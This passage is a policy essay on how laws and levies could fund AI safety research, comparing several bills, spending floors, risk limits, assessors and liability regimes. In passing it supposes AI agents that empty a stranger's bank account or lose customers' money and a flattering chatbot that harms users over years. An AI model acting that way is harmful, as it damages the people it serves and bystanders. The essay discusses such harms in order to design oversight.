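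When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised version wouldn't override stronger state laws, so California could still add a rule on disclosing research spending.

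The MONITOR Act would give developers the clearest reason to pay for evidence, since they couldn't release a model without it. But they would fund the evidence the regulator asked for and might neglect everything else. If the regulator tested only whether models could help with weapons, the Act would give developers no reason to fund research on manipulation.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could free a lot of computing power, but a company could sell it to customers instead of using it for safety. The Act's liability rule might do more for safety research, because a company that had to pay when its agent emptied a stranger's bank account would want better ways to control agents. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

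A small addition could make any of these proposals more useful to research funders. After each evaluation, the regulator could publish the safety questions it couldn't answer, and developers could report each year what they had done about each one. Public funders and donors would then have a list of problems found in real models, without officials choosing anyone's projects.

### Objections to binding developers

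Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some research secret. Anthropic said that its cuts to METR's report protected information that could help other developers move faster. Sharing such information is dangerous as well as commercially harmful if the methods make models more capable. Spending totals reveal very little about those methods. A confidential audit reveals more, but only to people bound to keep it secret. The concern applies most strongly to the AI Futures Project's floor because companies would have to publish code, though it allows exceptions for matters such as a model's architecture. A government could also reduce the risk by letting auditors, rather than the company, decide what stays secret.

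In the United States, developers might argue that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when X challenged a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring developers to report how many dollars they spend on interpretability should be much harder to challenge than one requiring them to publish their opinion on whether AI threatens humanity, because spending is a fact about the business.

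Producers have also challenged levies on free-speech grounds. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom producers that paid mainly for generic advertising, because it made them subsidise speech they disagreed with. Four years later it upheld a similar charge on beef because the advertisements were the government's own message. An American AI levy would therefore be legally safest as an ordinary tax that a public agency spends on research, rather than a fee that developers pay to a private safety group.

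Officials' lack of expertise is a more practical difficulty. Bengio and colleagues themselves doubt that governments can quickly build the skill needed for reliable technical evaluations, which is one reason they want developers to prove their systems are safe. A review of a proposed oversight framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warns that checks before release would bind developers only as far as the responsible federal centre had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluations might be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors.

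The objection that officials lack expertise applies more to a spending floor than to a levy. A levy mainly requires accountants, and public research funders already know how to run grant competitions. A spending floor requires people who can tell whether an experiment on a frontier model was done for safety, which even the researchers involved may dispute. Anyone who doubts officials' expertise should therefore prefer the levy, even though it is the heavier intervention.

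Developers might also move research abroad. That is a serious problem for a floor on research budgets, because a company can move a laboratory more easily than it can give up a large market. Britain charges its gambling levy to operators licensed to serve British customers, wherever they are based, and an AI levy could likewise apply to sales in the country. It would still not apply to companies that sell nothing there.

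The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. If American companies had to give a quarter of their computing power to safety, Chinese companies without such a rule might catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. That may be partly true, but the project also wants American companies to publish any advance in capabilities from their safety allocation, which would help anyone trying to catch up. A 1 per cent levy would affect a race much less than a 25 per cent floor.

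Finally, rules meant to restrain large companies can protect them from smaller competitors. An audit that costs $5 million would take 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion research budget but 10 per cent of a $50 million one. The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, while an earlier federal draft set the threshold at $50 million. A levy can also exempt the first few hundred million dollars of revenue, so that a growing company doesn't face a sudden bill.

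Exempting small companies carries some risk, because a small company can release a dangerous model. It may be reasonable to excuse small companies from funding safety research but not from testing their models. Bengio and colleagues would base scrutiny on a system's capability rather than the company's size, with the most scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and little for low-risk academic work.

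### Regulating results instead

Some people who favour strict regulation would still let developers choose their own research. A government could set a limit on risk and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose one company can make its agents safe enough with $20 million of monitoring, while another needs $200 million of new research because its agents have more freedom. A risk limit would let each spend what it needs, whereas a one-third spending minimum would require the same share from both.

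Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, similarly argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. He says independent verifiers should compete with one another and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. This could work well for common harms, because regulators would soon notice if a verifier approved agents that then lost customers' money every week.

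Penalising verifiers after the outcome is known works less well for a catastrophe, because nobody can wait for one to happen. The AI Futures Project would instead have several assessors, with the same access as employees, forecast each company's risk, and the government would average their forecasts. The project considers this the best regime if done well, because a company would benefit only from steps that reduced danger, including research.

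Its example shows how much would depend on the assessors' judgement. It allows each of three companies an average existential risk of 1 per cent a month, which would add up to about 42 per cent over 18 months. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. The project would accept this much risk only because it thinks the danger at full speed would be much greater. Assessors who disagree about that danger could give the same company very different scores, and companies would press them for low scores.

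Liability is another way to regulate results. If developers had to pay for foreseeable harm, they would have a financial reason to find out how to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Courts would also struggle to award damages for a harm whose cause nobody had researched, such as harm from years of talking to a flattering chatbot.

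The AI Futures Project concedes that a limit on near-term risk may not encourage long-run safety research. A company that had already met its own limit would have no reason to pay for a discovery that mainly made its competitors' models safer. A levy could pay for such research, even in a country that regulated results well.
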